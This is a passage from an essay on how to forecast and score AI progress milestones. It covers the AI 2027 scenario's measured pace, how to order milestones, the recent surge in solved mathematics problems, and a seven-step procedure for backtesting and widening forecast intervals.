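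The AI 2027 scenario made the opposite error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Giving equal weight to each of the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, raises the average to 75%.

The result also depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model at the scenario's speed. Forecasters should therefore publish the exact curve they want scored.

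### Right order, wrong date

Suppose a forecaster expects milestones A, B and C after 12, 24 and 36 months. If they arrive after 6, 12 and 18 months, the order was right but progress was twice as fast as expected, so the forecaster should revise the rate. If they arrive after 20, 16 and 36 months, the pace was about right but B came before A, so the forecaster should revise the order. Checking each date separately would show errors in both cases without distinguishing the two problems.

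Forecasters can score the order by counting how many of the milestone pairs ranked in the forecast arrived in the predicted sequence. A pair can count even if only one of its milestones has been reached, because that one came first. They can therefore start to test an order years before they can test all its dates. If both milestones in a pair arrived with the same model, the pair is a tie and shouldn't count either way.

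Pimpale and colleagues' central dates had AI reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified nine months before it reached the expert baseline on RE-Bench. AI reached the RE-Bench baseline first, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9%. The forecast intervals overlapped so much that the researchers had no strong basis for predicting which would come first, but a reader who saw only the central dates would have expected SWE-bench Verified to.

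The predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* give a better example of a reliable partial order. AI did not clearly manage the harder task before the easier one in any of the five categories. Ordering tasks across categories is riskier. The January forecasts rated a birthday party as far more likely than a publishable mathematics paper, yet by August there was stronger evidence of success for the mathematics paper. A forecaster who ordered tasks only within each category would have avoided this mistake.

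### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics provides the clearest test of a steady rate. In December 2026 djbinder counted how many of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved. AI's recent wave of results resolved 32 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year.

There were at most 31 resolutions in those 34 years, or fewer than one a year. At that rate, a forecaster would have expected about 0.5 in the latest six months and given a 92% chance to no more than one. Even at the record year's pace, the expected number would have been two, and the chance of 32 or more about 2 in 10²⁷.

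That calculation treats the resolutions as independent, but a single method or model may have solved several of the problems. If the 32 had come in three batches, the probability would be far less extreme, because three arrivals would not be surprising at the record pace. But each batch would then contain about ten famous problems, when no earlier year had produced more than four, so the steady rate would still not fit the data.

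The way the list was made also matters. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom kept adding to the Erdős list, and a growing list can yield more solutions a month even if mathematicians work no faster. A fixed top 100 avoids that problem, but if the ranking draws on papers written after a problem was solved, solved problems will rank too high. *Q* (2026), a comparison of the pace of discovery in several fields, proposes using lists made beforehand, such as David Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. In August it judged an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure.

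The size of an acceleration also depends on what forecasters count. In software security, *Q* found that discoveries of more severe flaws had generally accelerated less than discoveries of flaws overall. So a forecaster can't assume that AI has sped up all of mathematics as much as it has sped up the top 100.

A forecaster who allowed for a faster rate might still have given an interval that missed the outcome. Suppose that, before the six months began, a forecaster gave a 90% chance to the old rate and a 10% chance to one 50 times as high. The overall chance of zero or one resolution would still be 83%, so an 80% interval could be just 0 to 1. At the faster rate there could be 20 or 30 resolutions, but readers couldn't tell that from the interval. Forecasters who think the pace might jump should state the probability of a jump separately.

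### A procedure for dating milestones

The evidence from archaeology and from past AI forecasts supports the following procedure:

1. **Fix the tests.** Write down the milestones before any results arrive, with the benchmark version, pass mark, permitted software and the person who will judge unclear cases. Costa's reporting list is a good template. The mathematics paper in *Hurtling through 2026* became disputed because the task combined finding a proof with explaining it well. Automated Coder needs a substitute that outsiders can observe.
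2. **State the partial order.** Include only comparisons that follow from the definitions or have evidence other than the estimated dates.
3. **Date the anchors.** Give each one a range, from the last test that AI failed to the first that it passed, and treat milestones passed by the same release as one event.
4. **Allow the rate to change.** Give separate probabilities to slower, unchanged and faster progress, and work out the dates for each case.
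5. **Compare the dates with and without the order.** If the order creates gaps that the evidence for the separate dates doesn't support, use wider ranges or merge the events.
6. **Backtest at several cut-offs.** At each one, use only the scores, benchmarks and difficulty estimates available at the time. A single cut-off in September 2024, like the one that Ho and colleagues chose, mainly tests how a method copes with reasoning models. Compare the forecasts with a simple trend, and score the milestones still open as well as those reached.
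7. **Widen the intervals by the observed error.** Use the size of past misses, including those from cut-offs where the method did badly.

For the last step, suppose that a milestone has a median wait of 24 months and an 80% interval of 12 to 48 months, a factor of 2 either way. In ten backtests with intervals of the same relative width, the actual waits differed from the medians by these factors, in either direction:

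1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 4.5

Only six of the ten errors are within a factor of 2, so the intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered only 60%. A factor of 2.6 would have covered eight. But if the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten past errors. It therefore has only an 8 in 11 (73%) chance of being below 2.6, and a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of being below 3.0. Using 3.0 widens the interval to 8–72 months.

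If most errors are in the same direction, the forecaster should consider moving the median too. The AI Futures Project did this for AI 2027, whose scenario ran from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the original pace, those events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This correction assumes that one factor applies to every later milestone and stays the same. By October 2026 Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, so a forecaster who had kept the 65% figure would have corrected too far.

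Trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best backtest also makes the errors look too small. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) adapts a correction for this from finance. Before calculating the correction, Saks predicted that it would widen the interval of one well-known AGI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the result was 1.285. The original interval may still be too narrow, because the correction accounts for the search for a good fit but not for the chance that progress changes pace.

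Backtests have the same correlation problem as milestones. If ten cut-offs all precede the acceleration of 2024, their errors mostly reflect that one surprise, while ten later cut-offs may contain no surprise of that kind. The 82% figure is reliable only if the next error resembles the past ones, and a record with only one or two changes of pace can't establish that. The forecaster still has to judge how likely another change is, and should publish that probability alongside the interval so that others can score it.
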